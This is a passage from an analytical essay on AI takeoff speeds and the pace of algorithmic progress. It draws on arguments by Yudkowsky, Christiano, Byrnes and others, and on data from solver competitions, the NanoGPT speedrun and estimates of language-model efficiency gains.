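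Yudkowsky's main evidence, like Byrnes's, was the small difference between human and chimpanzee brains. Natural selection shaped the human brain for making hand axes and outwitting rivals, yet humans can also build nuclear reactors, so a small change in design can bring ability in many fields at once. In 2021 he added that a system with 19 of the 20 critical insights need not have 95% of the ability of a system with all 20. An hour before the first nuclear pile sustained a chain reaction, its predecessor was almost critical but of no use as a source of power.

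If algorithms had to become a million times as efficient before general ability was affordable, they might get there through 600 improvements of about 2.3% each, or through three improvements of a hundredfold each. With the small improvements, the first general-purpose system would barely exceed the required efficiency, and similar gains would probably continue to arrive. With the large ones, it might exceed the required efficiency by up to a hundredfold, and years could pass before the next gain.

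The evidence from evolution is weaker than it looks, because it is one case and evolution did not select for scientific ability, which could therefore change abruptly as a side effect. Engineers do aim for usefulness, so they should achieve it more gradually. Much of what separates us from our Stone Age ancestors also accumulated after the brain reached roughly its present form. *Any rebuttals of Christiano and AI Impacts on takeoff speeds*, a forum post otherwise sympathetic to sudden change, suggests that a general AI placed in the Stone Age would be inefficient at taking over the world. That fits Hanson's emphasis on accumulated knowledge, though chimpanzees had just as long to accumulate it and did not.

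For language models, Genewein and colleagues' judgement that most efficiency gains come from many small changes also favours Hanson. But counting improvements can be misleading, because one large change can contribute as much as hundreds of small ones. If 300 small changes together make a system a thousand times as efficient, and one large change makes it a thousand times as efficient again, the large change accounts for half of the progress in orders of magnitude.

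### Workarounds and easy gains

According to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano took up Hanson's side in a 2018 post called "Takeoff Speeds". He expects slightly worse systems to come before any extremely capable one, and to be valuable enough that developers push them as far as they can. He thought a gradual takeoff was more likely, but put the chance of a fast one at about one in three.

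Christiano's argument bears on how much an AI would have left to gain at human level. Developers can run software faster, copy it, enlarge it and give it a vast memory. He argues that they would use these advantages before the AI matched a person, to make up for whatever it was still bad at. A system with poor judgement might compete with a skilled employee by trying a thousand approaches in the time the employee tries one. By the time its judgement matched the employee's, it would already be trying a thousand approaches. Sudden-takeoff stories, by contrast, often have an AI match a person first and then gain all of these advantages at once.

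Current language models look much like this. They have read more than any person could, they write faster, and developers run many copies of them. They still fail at some tasks that an ordinary office worker can complete.

If Christiano is right, the jump at human level will be small, but a lot of algorithmic progress could still remain. Developers use up the system's advantages early, mainly computation, copies and accumulated text, to make up for a weakness that a better algorithm could later remove. In the bottom row of the table, 99.9% of the computation compensates for one missing idea, so finding it could cut the computation needed by up to a factor of a thousand.

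Byrnes thinks language-model research already works this way. In *Foom & Doom 1* he describes researchers making up for a missing core of intelligence with "scale" (computation) and "schlep" (laborious research and development). His example is adapting AI to do industrial design. Economists who see AI as a normal technology expect people to do a lot of work to adapt it, while many AI researchers expect other AIs to do that work. Byrnes says a system with the missing core would not need this adaptation, because it could work out the job for itself, as a person does.

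He also believes that no amount of scaling and laborious engineering will turn language models into general-purpose AI, but that is a separate claim. If the core exists and brute force is enough anyway, the first general-purpose system will be an enormous workaround, and the savings Byrnes predicts from his new paradigm would come later, as further algorithmic progress.

Engineers would keep improving a workaround until a proper solution arrived. Suppose the workaround initially needs a thousand times as much compute as the proper solution, and ten years of refinement cut that compute by a factor of fifty. The proper solution then cuts it by only a further factor of twenty. The total reduction is still a thousandfold, but most of it comes from small improvements to the workaround.

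### What would hold gradual progress back?

Byrnes answers Christiano by asking what obstacle would set the pace of progress. One can argue that developers will have used any particular easy gain by the time a system reaches human level, but not that they will have used every ingredient, because then nothing would be holding the system back. For progress to be gradual, some obstacle must let a paradigm do impressive work yet keep it from superintelligence through hundreds of person-years of experiments. Byrnes can't think of one for a brain-like system. He adds that if researchers did get stuck, they could draw on something like 100,000 neuroscience papers about the details of how the brain works.

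Byrnes describes the disagreement in Bostrom's terms. People who expect language models to lead quickly to superintelligence usually assume that recalcitrance is high and rising, but that the effort going into AI rises even faster as AIs join in. Byrnes expects recalcitrance to be low once the right paradigm appears, so little effort would be enough.

His demand is reasonable, but there could be many small obstacles rather than one, as in Hanson's picture. Suppose a new paradigm has 300 minor defects, each of which takes one person a year to understand and fix. It would improve gradually over 300 person-years, and nobody could point to a single defect that was holding it back. A dozen people would need 25 years, while a few hundred might finish in a year or two if they could work in parallel.

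In a note added in July 2026, Byrnes says it is somewhat misleading to claim, as many do, that language models have a long tail of improvements adding up to many orders of magnitude. To the extent that the claim is true, he attributes it to features that a brain-like system would not share, particularly the reliance on large amounts of data and computation. He therefore allows that something like a long tail may exist for systems built on language models, and his argument against gradual progress applies only to brain-like systems, which nobody has built.

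### When no substitute works

Sebastian Benthall makes the case for a cap. Benthall (2017), in *Don't Fear the Reaper*, starts from Bostrom's equation and lets the effort going into an AI grow with its intelligence $I$, since a smarter AI contributes more to its own improvement. If recalcitrance stays constant, intelligence grows exponentially. Benthall then lets recalcitrance rise with intelligence too:

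$$\frac{dI}{dt} = \frac{\alpha_o I + \beta_o}{\alpha_r I + \beta_r}.$$

The subscript $o$ marks the constants for effort and $r$ those for recalcitrance. As $I$ becomes large, the right-hand side approaches the constant $\alpha_o/\alpha_r$. Intelligence then grows by the same amount each year, and there is no explosion. (Benthall says that Bostrom never mentions rising recalcitrance. He does, as a consequence of researchers making the easiest improvements first.)

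The result depends on how steeply recalcitrance rises. If effort is proportional to $I$ and recalcitrance to $I^k$, with $k$ above zero, then intelligence eventually grows like $t^{1/k}$. Benthall's case is $k = 1$. With $k = 1/2$, growth is quadratic, so intelligence increases a hundredfold when the time increases tenfold. Progress slows as $k$ rises, but it never stops, because a cap on intelligence would require recalcitrance to become infinite.

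Benthall argues that this happens for prediction, which he considers an essential part of intelligence. He models a predictor that uses Bayes' rule, the formula for revising beliefs in light of data. The predictor could calculate more accurately until its calculations were exact, and faster until it reached the limit of its hardware. It cannot improve its prior, the beliefs it holds before seeing any data, because any sensible reason for changing them would itself be data. Its only other way to improve is to get better data, which it has to do by observing the world, not by thinking.

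The first two limits are real, but a system could be far from reaching them, even a million times less efficient than they allow. The argument about the prior proves too much. Researchers often discover from experiments that one architecture learns better than another, and using the better one gives the next system a better prior. In Benthall's terms they have used data, but the only data they needed were the results of their own experiments. His point about data is more persuasive. Some questions can't be answered without a clinical trial or a season's harvest, and no algorithm can make the crop grow faster. The computation needed for experiments may limit AI research in a similar way.

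If nobody can solve a necessary subproblem or get around it, the first general-purpose system won't exist. Once such a system exists, it must by definition be about as good as skilled people at nearly everything, so a hard subproblem could only cap some ability near the human level. If a research project takes ten weeks, four of which go to a step that AI cannot speed up, and AI makes the other six weeks' work 100 times as fast, the project still takes a little over four weeks, a total speed-up of about 2.5 times.

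### Where five candidates stood in 2026

**Continual learning.** Developers make up for a model's frozen weights with notes, long conversations and other scaffolding. Astra's gains from a better harness show that this can work well within a test, but an employee has to keep learning for years.

A proper method might save less computation than one would expect. Suppose an agent rereads 100,000 tokens of notes before producing 25,000 tokens of new work, and every token takes the same computation. Rereading then accounts for 80% of the total, so removing it would cut the agent's computation by at most a factor of five, and by less if engineers already store the results of earlier readings. The larger benefit could come from copies of a program sharing what they learn in a way that people cannot. Bostrom imagines a billion copies that regularly synchronise what they know, so that each has learned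 everything that any of them learned in the previous hour.

**Learning from few examples.** Developers have mostly avoided having to solve this subproblem by using more data. Waymo's self-driving cars, for example, have driven over 100,000 times as far as Florida requires a learner to drive under supervision, assuming the learner averages 30 miles an hour. This comparison understates the learner's experience, since a sixteen-year-old has spent years watching traffic and moving through the world. DeepMind's AlphaStar, a 2019 program for the strategy game StarCraft II, began by imitating 971,000 games between human players, which would take more than eighteen years to play continuously at ten minutes a game.

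A trained language model can often learn a new task from a few examples, and Astra worked out games that came without instructions, but only after training on a vast amount of other material. Of the five candidates, learning from little data seems to leave the most room for later progress, because compensating for its absence takes up so much of the training. For a model of a given size, a method that learned the same things from a thousandth of the data would need about a thousandth of the computation.

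**Reliability on long tasks.** Small error rates compound. If a task has $n$ steps and each succeeds independently with probability $q$, the whole task succeeds with probability $q^n$. If the workflows on which Astra scored 41.4% typically had 20 equally difficult steps, that score would correspond to about 95.7% reliability per step. Finishing 90% of the workflows would require about 99.5% reliability per step, or roughly an eighth as many errors. Ilya Sutskever said in 2023 that if language models disappointed economically, the reason would be reliability. He compared them to self-driving cars, which seem able to do everything but still need a long period of further work.

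Running a system several times can compensate for its unreliability. A system that succeeds 41.4% of the time will succeed at least once in five independent attempts about 93% of the time, using five times the computation. Someone still has to recognise the successful attempt, and the extra attempts are wasted if the system makes the same mistake every time. Repetition therefore improves reliability for fairly little extra computation when a program can check the answers, but when nothing can check them, it only produces more answers of unknown quality.

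**Choosing research questions.** In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes compares today's AIs to people who can do narrow parts of a project but need angels to assign the tasks and keep the project on track. ARC-AGI-3 is some evidence against him, because a player has to discover the aim of each game as well as how to reach it. But the designers gave each game an aim, and a player can quickly tell whether they have found it. A research question may have no useful answer, and it can take years to find that out.

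A system that is bad at choosing research questions could compensate by trying more of them. If one in five of a good researcher's ideas works out and only one in fifty of the system's does, the system needs ten times as many experiments to get the same number of results. That is practical when each experiment is a short program, but much less so when it is a large training run. Getting better at choosing questions would then count as algorithmic progress, because it could reduce the number of experiments needed by up to a factor of ten.

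**Judging work with no automatic check.** A program can verify every step of a mathematical proof written in a formal language, but it can't determine whether the theorem was worth proving or, as with OpenAI's published proofs, whether readers can follow the argument.

This subproblem limits the workarounds for the others. Making repeated attempts or trying many research questions helps only if someone can recognise a good attempt or an interesting result. Reinforcement learning needs a reward, so where no program can supply one, developers have to use ratings from people or another model. A system can learn to get high ratings without doing better work. Byrnes makes this point about AI safety research, where people have often found mistaken ideas impressive.

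Of the five subproblems, judgement therefore looks most likely to limit progress, though it would probably slow progress rather than stop it. Human experts develop judgement without an automatic check, through argument, replication and years of seeing which ideas last. An AI could learn from the record of that work. Where the record is thin, it would have to wait for new results, as people do, and making its other algorithms more efficient would not shorten the wait.

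## How much do methods improve after they first work?

Developers who get a method to work for the first time rarely know how inefficient it is. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (Byrnes, 2026) describes two views on how much its efficiency can then improve. One holds that people working on a machine-learning problem soon come close to the best efficiency their data and hardware allow, and that only a new paradigm takes them much further. The other holds that a very large number of improvements are possible, which take many thousands of person-years to discover and together increase efficiency by orders of magnitude.

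Byrnes loosely associates the first view with Paul Christiano, who in 2018 imagined giving good graduate students from 1990 a big budget and all the technology of 2017 except its AI. Christiano thought it plausible that twenty of them could nearly match the state of the art in three years. Sixty person-years of work would then replace 27 years of research on learning algorithms.

Byrnes mostly agrees, although he expects a sudden takeoff and Christiano expects a gradual one. If either is right, little algorithmic progress would be left for later unless the paradigm changed again. If the other school is right, improvements could continue for many years after the first general-purpose system.

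One way to test these expectations is to fix a target, such as a level of accuracy at recognising images, and track how the cost of reaching it falls. If the first school is right, the cost should drop steeply and soon level off. If the second is right, it should keep falling by similar percentages for a long time. (A cost that has levelled off is ambiguous, because people may simply have stopped trying to reduce it.)

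### Chess, Go and solvers

Grace collected figures on six areas of research up to 2013. In the table below, integer programming means finding the best plan when some quantities must be whole numbers. Boolean satisfiability (SAT) means finding out whether any combination of true and false values makes a logical formula true.

| Area | Pace of improvement | Complication |
|---|---|---|
| Chess | About 50 Elo rating points a year for four decades | Hardware supplied roughly half |
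| Go | About one stone of handicap a year for three decades | Hardware supplied roughly half |
| Integer programming | Some solvers doubled in speed each year | The problem drew attention because of its progress |
| SAT | 5 to 15% a year | Individual problems varied widely |
| Factoring | The record grew by about 5.5 digits a year | Computing power also rose about ten-thousandfold |
| Physics simulation | Software contributed about as much as hardware | Advocates of simulation probably chose the examples |
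| Machine learning | Steeply diminishing gains in percentage accuracy | Some vision tasks had recently sped up |

Chess ratings convert only roughly into savings of computation. Chess programmers estimate that doubling a processor's speed adds about 60 Elo points. If software supplied 25 of the 50 points gained each year, its yearly contribution was equivalent to about 0.4 doublings of speed, or a 1.3-fold gain. Over forty years this compounds to a gain of about 100,000-fold. Under an older estimate, that a sixfold increase in speed adds about 200 points, the total is closer to 10,000-fold. Either total is large for a field that was supposed to be near its ceiling after a few years.

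Progress was smoother in some areas than in others. In one series of Go matches between programs and strong young players, the handicap a program needed to win fell from seventeen stones to thirteen in one year, but at another time did not change for three years. The best chess program's rating jumped in 2008 with the release of Rybka 3 and then barely moved until Grace's data ended.

"Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains" reports that harder problems improved faster in SAT competitions between 2007 and 2011. Handcrafted and industrial problems that had taken less than a second became about 9% quicker to solve each year, while those that had taken over 100 seconds became 24% quicker. If slow problems improve more, progress on any one problem should decline as it becomes quick to solve. A general-purpose system that barely fits on the largest available cluster would be a slow problem, so one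 might expect the computation it needs to fall fastest at the beginning.

Part of this pattern is probably chance. A problem that every program happened to handle badly in one competition will tend to look easier in the next, even if the programs haven't changed. By one of Grace's measures, the easiest randomly generated problems took longer to solve in later competitions. The programs probably didn't get worse at them, so the measurements must contain a lot of noise.

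The researcher João Marques-Silva compiled records for individual problems that show much larger early gains. One problem took 1,805 seconds to solve in 1994, 0.11 seconds in 1996 and 0.01 seconds in 2001. None of the programs he listed solved another of the problems during that period. However, he chose the problems to illustrate fast progress, and it is unclear what hardware the programs ran on.

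Grace warns about this kind of selection throughout her report, because people write about problems where progress is fast and often have a reason to make it look impressive. For example, she quotes a claim that between 1970 and 1995 algorithms sped up certain physics simulations by seven orders of magnitude and hardware by three, but the claim comes from a document arguing for more simulation. She trusts competitions more than retrospective surveys, because the organisers choose the problems before anyone knows the results. Even in competitions, qualities that are easy to measure probably improve faster than the vaguer ones people care about. Her figures are therefore better evidence of how fast algorithms can improve than of how fast they usually do.

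Machine learning seemed to fit the first school best. The computer scientist Ernest Davis told her colleague that a trivial method often did fairly well, a medium amount of work improved it notably, and even enormous effort after that gained very little. But the field had reached the limit only of the methods it was using, and an older method could still improve a lot. In 2012 AlexNet used that older method to cut the error rate in an image-recognition contest to about 15%, when everyone else had about 25%. Yann LeCun attributed the win to a well-established kind of network, an extremely efficient implementation on graphics chips, a large dataset and eight months of trying out tricks.

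### Textbook algorithms

Choosing problems that appear in textbooks avoids some of the selection effects in Grace's sample. *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve?* (Sherry and Thompson, 2021) used 57 textbooks and more than 1,137 research papers to trace 113 families of algorithms, where the algorithms in a family all solve the same problem. The paper considered only exact algorithms and counted an improvement when a new one reduced the worst-case number of steps for large inputs. The average family had 1.44 improvements after its first algorithm.

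Just under half of the algorithm families improved little or not at all. Another 14% improved by more than 1,000% a year on average, usually because the first algorithm needed a number of steps that grew exponentially with problem size and a later one did not. The median family improved by 6% a year on problems with a thousand items, 15% with a million and 28% with a billion. Hardware improved faster than the median family at all three sizes.

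One of the transformed families of algorithms constructs the most efficient tree for looking up items. The obvious method takes exponential time. In 1971, Donald Knuth found a method that doesn't, and T. C. Hu and Alan Tucker found one whose running time grows only slightly faster than the number of items. No exact method has improved on that growth rate since. Almost all the progress in this family, a huge speedup on large problems, came within one year.

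Families that barely improved may have received little attention, resisted everyone's efforts or already reached their best possible form. Sorting by comparing pairs of items, for example, is close to a proven limit. Any such method needs at least $\log_2(n!)$ comparisons in the worst case to sort $n$ items, which is about 18.5 million for a million items. Merge sort, which dates from the 1940s, needs at most about 19 million. No other comparison method can reduce that number by more than 3%, although programmers can still make each comparison faster.

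Sherry and Thompson contrast large but infrequent improvements in algorithms with steady improvement in hardware. Their definition of an improvement makes this contrast stronger. It excludes a change that makes a program three times as fast on every problem, because the running time still grows at the same rate. It also excludes a method that finds a nearly perfect answer much sooner. They did check that newer algorithms whose running time grows more slowly generally don't have higher fixed overhead, but this check leaves out most of the small gains that the second school has in mind.

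Training a neural network is a search for a good enough answer, and nobody has proved how little computation it could take. The textbook record is therefore a reason to expect that some parts of an AI system are already near their limits, but we can't tell from it which parts those are or when the whole system will reach its limit.

### Reaching AlexNet's accuracy again

Hernandez and Brown (2020) found in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* that the number of operations needed to train a network to AlexNet's accuracy fell 44-fold between 2012 and 2019, halving about every 16 months. They trained later networks until each one matched AlexNet's accuracy of 79.1%, counting an image as correct if any of the network's five guesses was right, and then counted the operations used.

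| Network | Saving relative to AlexNet |
|---|---|
| GoogLeNet (2014) | 4.3 times |
| MobileNet v1 (2017) | 11 times |
| ShuffleNet v1 (2017) | 21 times |
| ShuffleNet v2 (2018) | 25 times |
| EfficientNet-b0 (2019) | 44 times |

GoogLeNet needed 1/11 as many passes through the images, though each pass took 2.6 times as much computation. EfficientNet needed 1/22 as many passes, and each took half as much computation. Hernandez and Brown credit the savings in computation to several ideas, including sparser connections, a technique that keeps the signals inside a network at a stable scale, shortcuts between layers and an automated search for better designs. The total doesn't count the work of finding these ideas, including any computation used by the automated search.

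The figure of 44 is also imprecise. AlexNet nearly reached its final accuracy after 62 of its 90 passes through the training data, and stopping there would have reduced the measured saving to a factor of 30. Smoothing the schedule that set how fast the later networks adjusted their weights often changed their measured efficiency by a factor of two to four, with little effect on their final accuracy. The trend did hold at a higher accuracy target, as the computation needed to train a network to match the more accurate ResNet-50 fell tenfold in four years, a halving time of 17 months.

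Hernandez and Brown think such measurements miss the largest gains. The measurements begin with the first system to reach a target, and that system may already have reduced the computation required from an infeasible amount to a large but feasible one. They give the example of Go, where a scaled-up version of DQN, a DeepMind program that learned simple video games, could easily have needed a thousand times as much computation as AlphaGo to play as well. Nobody ran that experiment, so the saving doesn't appear in any record of falling computation requirements. Hernandez and Brown suggest that efficiency may often improve faster before a capability appears than afterwards.

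This is a good reason to think that the usual figures understate algorithmic progress as a whole. It is a weaker reason to expect more progress after the first general-purpose system, because the missing gains come before the first success. If brute force would have needed a thousand times the computation, the system's makers will already have found that saving. The argument does apply to abilities the first system lacks. A later algorithm might make one of these possible, and a measure based on matching the first system would not count that gain.

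AlphaZero matched the strength of AlphaGo Zero about a year later with roughly an eighth of the computation. Its full training run used 4.4 times less computation than AlphaGo Zero's, and it reached the same strength a little over halfway through. Hernandez and Brown lacked the information to extend the comparison back to the version of AlphaGo that beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, so the eightfold saving excludes any gains between that version and AlphaGo Zero. The saving also came largely from one research group, which makes it a poor guide to the pace of a whole field.

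The computation needed to train OpenAI's program for the video game Dota 2 fell even faster. Two months after the program's match against the world champions, OpenAI trained a new copy from scratch to the same level with a fifth of the computation. But the original had trained for ten months while the game's makers changed the rules about every two weeks, and some of its training went into adapting to those changes. The training of the first general-purpose system might also go through many changes of plan, and repeating it with the final plan would save computation without any new discovery.

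### GPT-2 for $73

OpenAI trained GPT-2, an early large language model, in 2019. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of the company, estimates that this took 32 of Google's TPU v3 chips a week and cost about $43,000. By January 2026, his program nanochat could match GPT-2's combined score on 22 tests of knowledge and reasoning after three hours of training on eight Nvidia H100 chips, for about $73, according to a note that Willison (2026) reproduces. The cost had fallen about 600-fold in seven years, or by a factor of about 2.5 each year.

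In *Beating GPT-2 for <<$100*, Karpathy credits the 600-fold reduction in training cost to better hardware, software, algorithms and data, and thinks that further reductions are possible. Byrnes has suggested what factor each might have contributed, and the yearly rates in the table are calculated from his factors.

| Source of the saving | Over seven years | Per year |
|---|---|---|
| Cheaper computation from hardware | 6 times | 1.29 times |
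| Better learning algorithms | 5 times | 1.26 times |
| Code that uses the chips better | 2.5 times | 1.14 times |
| Better training data | 8 times | 1.35 times |
| All together | 600 times | 2.5 times |

Excluding hardware improvements, algorithmic progress cut the cost of the training by a factor of about 100, or by nearly half each year. The largest part of that came from data. GPT-2 learned from web pages that Reddit users had linked to, whereas nanochat learned from a carefully filtered collection of educational text, which is good preparation for tests of knowledge. This breakdown is a plausible guess rather than a measurement, and Byrnes says he has never trained a language model and didn't check the details. Hardware and software are also hard to separate, because programmers wrote some of the faster code specifically for newer chips.

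Byrnes takes the case as modest support for the first school. He argues that better use of the chips has a ceiling, since a chip cannot be busy more than 100% of the time and a number cannot take up less than one bit. He expects a brain-like paradigm that would not depend on training data, so the eightfold saving from data would not occur. The remaining factors of 5 and 2.5 would make the system only 12.5 times as efficient after seven years. However, if the first general-purpose system is a language model, there is no reason to exclude the saving from data.

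The price has fallen further since January. On nanochat's leaderboard, the training time dropped from 3.04 hours on January 29 to 2.76 on February 5. By March 14 it was 1.65 hours, according to RepoPilot, a service that summarises code repositories. At the same hourly price, that run would cost about $40, which brings the total reduction to more than a thousandfold. The later entries include a switch to another dataset and changes labelled "autoresearch", a label that suggests software agents searched for improvements.

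### Seventy-seven records in two years

A related contest, the NanoGPT speedrun, removes most of the difficulty of separating hardware gains from algorithmic gains, because the chips and the target stay the same. Contestants train a small language model on eight H100 chips until it predicts a standard collection of text to a required accuracy. METR (2026), a research organisation that measures the abilities of AI systems, examined 77 successive records from 36 contributors. Between May 2024 and March 2026, contributors cut the training time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes, a factor of 31.

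METR sorted the records by how hard each idea was to find. The ideas that needed little or moderate insight gave an improvement of about 21 times, and the deeper ideas multiplied that by about 1.5, bringing the total to 31 times. One contributor saved 30% by switching to a newly released software library, and others gained by adjusting settings. The deepest contribution, an optimizer called Muon, changes how a network updates its weights. Developers have since used it in much larger models, including Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5.

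So far this looks like the long series of small gains that the second school expects, but it didn't take thousands of person-years. If all 36 contributors had worked full-time for all 22 months, they would have spent only 66 person-years, and they surely spent far less. They could move quickly because other people had already done most of the research. By METR's classification, ideas taken directly from papers and software libraries made training 6.7 times as fast, adapted ideas made it another 3.0 times as fast, and ideas invented for the contest another 1.6 times. Christiano's students from 1990 would have had to come up with the borrowed ideas themselves, so the speedrun is a weak test of his claim.

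Most of the gain came early. By May 2025, after 21 records, the time was already down to about 3 minutes. The first 21 records had reduced it by roughly 14% of the new time each, while the next 56 averaged a little over 1%. A commenter on Byrnes's post reported that the training time $T$ fell steeply until about the twelfth record and more slowly afterwards, approximately as

$$T \propto N^{-0.53},$$

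where $N$ is the number of records. This predicts that the time should have halved between record 21 and record 77, which is close to what happened. On this curve there is no ceiling, but for each halving the total number of records has to grow 3.7-fold.

Measuring research effort by the number of records gives returns to research, $r$, of 0.53. This estimate is probably too low, because it ignores the research done before the contest began. Going from 21 records to 77 almost quadruples this measure of effort but adds only a little to all the work ever done on training language models.

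In July 2026, METR (2026) estimated that each further 1% cut in the speedrun's training time cost very roughly $2,500 of human labour. Halving the time again would take 69 such cuts, or about $170,000 if the price did not rise. A single run costs less than a dollar, so nobody would pay this to make the small model cheaper to train. On a training run that cost $100 million, however, a 1% saving would be worth $1 million. Developers of an expensive first general-purpose system would therefore have reason to pursue very small gains, provided that the gains appeared at full scale, though many of the speedrun's tricks may not work there.

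AI agents have begun to contribute, and four of the 77 records credit one alongside a person. One of those agents found that a setting in the program had had no effect for months. In Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026), two coding agents worked for two weeks on a version of the contest that allows changes only to the optimizer and related settings. After about 10,000 runs, they had reduced the number of training steps from 2,990, the best human result, to 2,930. This 2% improvement is consistent with the large gains in the contest having already been made.

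Researchers still disagree about the total saving in training since 2019, even for a model as well documented as GPT-2. METR cites Parker Whitfill's estimate that training on the same hardware had become 707 times as fast, and Hans Gundlach's that it had become about 75 times cheaper. Whitfill's figure includes code that gets more operations per second out of a chip. Their estimates of the yearly reduction in operations alone are much closer, at a factor of about 1.6 to 1.7. In *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress*, Gundlach gives 1.6 for training with the data and model size held fixed. Over seven years that comes to a factor of 27, compared with the factor of five that Byrnes allows for better learning algorithms.

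### Early or steady?

Four of the cases are detailed enough to compare an early period with a later one. The entries show how many times cheaper or faster reaching the same target became each year.

| Target | Early | Later |
|---|---|---|
| One SAT problem | About 130 times (1994–96) | 1.6 times (1996–2001) |
| AlexNet's accuracy | 2.1 times (2012–14) | 1.6 times (2014–19) |
| NanoGPT speedrun | 15 times (first year) | 2.4 times (next ten months) |
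| Nearly 1,900 integer-programming problems | 1.9 times | 1.9 times |

The integer-programming figure comes from Hernandez and Brown, who extended one of Grace's cases to 21 years of commercial software and found that speed doubled every 13 months. At that rate the solvers became almost 700,000 times as fast, while hardware improved about 1,500-fold. The man who designed the test and analysed the results ran a company that sold one of the solvers, so he had a reason to show large gains. He also measured algorithms for a related kind of optimisation problem, which had become 3,300 times as fast by 2004 but hardly improved between then and 2011.

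An integer-programming problem may suddenly become easy when someone finds the right trick, but this happens in different years for different problems, so the average over many problems improves smoothly. The same should be true of a general-purpose system if people measure it on a wide range of work. The computation it needs for a particular task might fall sharply within months, while the average improves more steadily.

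Steady progress may also require growing effort. Private investment in AI start-ups rose from $7 billion in 2012 to $40 billion in 2018, while the compute needed to match AlexNet was halving every 16 months. Each halving probably took more work than the one before. The first school could therefore be roughly right about returns to effort even where the chart shows steady progress.

Hardware also improved throughout these periods, which may have helped people find better algorithms. Otherwise, Grace's finding that hardware and algorithms often contributed about equally is a strange coincidence. In the Overcoming Bias post *Why Does Hardware Grow Like Algorithms*, Robin Hanson suggests that researchers may always have plenty of decent ideas but lack the computing power to explore most of them. Each new generation of chips would then let them try more ideas, and some would work. If he is right,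 algorithms would improve more slowly than they have in the past once computing power stopped growing.

The evidence supports a position between the two schools. The easiest gains usually come in the first few years after a method works, and smaller ones continue for a decade or more in fields that people keep caring about. The size of the early gains depends largely on how many known techniques the developers haven't yet applied. Developers would have few left to apply to a general-purpose system built from a mature language model. They might have many for a system built on a new paradigm, and could adopt them as quickly as in the early speedrun.

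## What has made language models more efficient?

Nanochat and the NanoGPT speedrun each concern one small model, and their records may not carry over to the much larger models that companies sell. Researchers estimate progress across the whole field by comparing many published models of different sizes and dates. The best-known estimate, from *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024), is that the compute needed to reach a given performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, a gain of nearly threefold each year.

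Later research suggests instead that much of this improvement came from using a few ideas in ever larger training runs, and from better training text. A laboratory that could not get more chips would lose the gains from larger runs.

### Halving every eight months

Ho and colleagues gathered records of more than 400 language models, of which 231 had enough information to use. They judged each model by its loss on standard collections of text, including Wikipedia articles. Loss measures how badly a model predicts the next word, so lower is better.

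Newer models are usually larger and train on more text, so the researchers had to separate the effect of scale from the effect of better methods. They began with a scaling law, a formula that predicts loss from a model's number of parameters, $N$, and the number of tokens it trains on, $D$. To represent better methods, they treated each model as though both numbers were larger than they really were, by a factor that grows steadily with the year of publication, $Y$:

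$$L = A\left(N e^{g_N (Y-Y_0)}\right)^{-\alpha} + B\left(D e^{g_D (Y-Y_0)}\right)^{-\beta}.$$

Here $Y_0$ is a reference year, and $g_N$ and $g_D$ are the yearly rates at which methods make better use of parameters and data. The researchers fitted the constants to their records. Training compute is about $6ND$, so effective compute grows at the sum of the two rates. If $g_N$ were 0.3 and $g_D$ were 0.7, for example, the compute needed for a given loss would halve every $\ln 2 / 1.0$ years, or a little over eight months.

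Ho and colleagues' preferred estimate is that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. Extending that trend from 2014 to 2023 gives a total efficiency gain of about 22,000-fold, while the compute used for training grew roughly a millionfold. They advise caution about the total because they did not observe a saving of even 10,000-fold anywhere in their records.

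The formula assumes that everyone who publishes at the same time has equally good methods, which is untrue. If the most skilled laboratories also have the largest budgets, some of the gains from their skill will be counted as gains from compute. In Epoch AI's 2026 essay *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Anson Ho accepts that this may be a devastating problem for his own paper. He cites Parker Whitfill's argument that the error could go in either direction, and that the true growth rate might be up to nine times slower than estimated.

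The formula also assumes that a better method saves the same proportion of compute in a small run as in a large one. Ho and colleagues tried versions in which the exponents $\alpha$ and $\beta$ could change over time, and these versions fitted the records almost as well. Compute budgets had grown as methods improved over the same decade, so it was hard to tell which version was right.

### Estimates from 1.6 to 60 times a year

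The 2024 study covers only pretraining. Developers have since put more effort into post-training, including reinforcement learning on reasoning. Newer estimates therefore tend to measure ability with exams and coding problems.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho and colleagues, December 2025) estimated a yearly efficiency gain of 6 times using its main method, with uncertainty intervals from 2 to 50, according to Epoch AI. A simpler statistical fit gave 20 times. Direct comparisons between models centred on 10 times, although single comparisons ranged from 2 to 400.

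The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published a higher estimate the same month, for catch-up progress alone. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) covers models released between 2023 and 2025. Its author, Aaron Scher, took a series of scores on an index of ten tests. For each score, he identified the models that reached it with less training compute than any earlier model, and measured how fast that compute fell. The median across the scores was a 16-fold reduction per year, and a weighted average gave nearly 60-fold.

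The yearly reduction varied enormously by score. It was about 9-fold for a score of 20, 210-fold for 25 and 30,000-fold for 45. Leaving out the score of 45 lowers the weighted average from 57 to about 25, so the median is the safer figure. A commenter on *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* blamed the high average on two models, Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, whose makers had supposedly used a lot of compute to make up for inefficient methods. When Scher removed both, the average fell to 44 and the median stayed at 16, and the commenter withdrew the claim.

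Other objections are harder to answer. Developers may have prepared newer models for these particular tests. Reasoning models also use much more compute when they run, which training compute doesn't include. Overall, Scher expected a 20-fold reduction over the following year, with an 80% interval from 2-fold to 200-fold.

The lowest recent figure, a gain of 1.57 times a year, comes from a controlled experiment. For Dwarkesh Podcast's *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (September 2026), Patel and Han trained small models with the published methods and data of each year from 2019 to 2025.

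| Estimate | What it measures | Gain per year |
|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues | Predicting text, 2012–2023 | About 3 times |
| Ho and others, December 2025 | Scores on many tests | 6 to 20 times |
| MIRI | Catch-up on an index of ten tests, 2023–2025 | 16 to 60 times |
| Patel and Han | Scores of small models on easy tests, 2019–2025 | 1.57 times |

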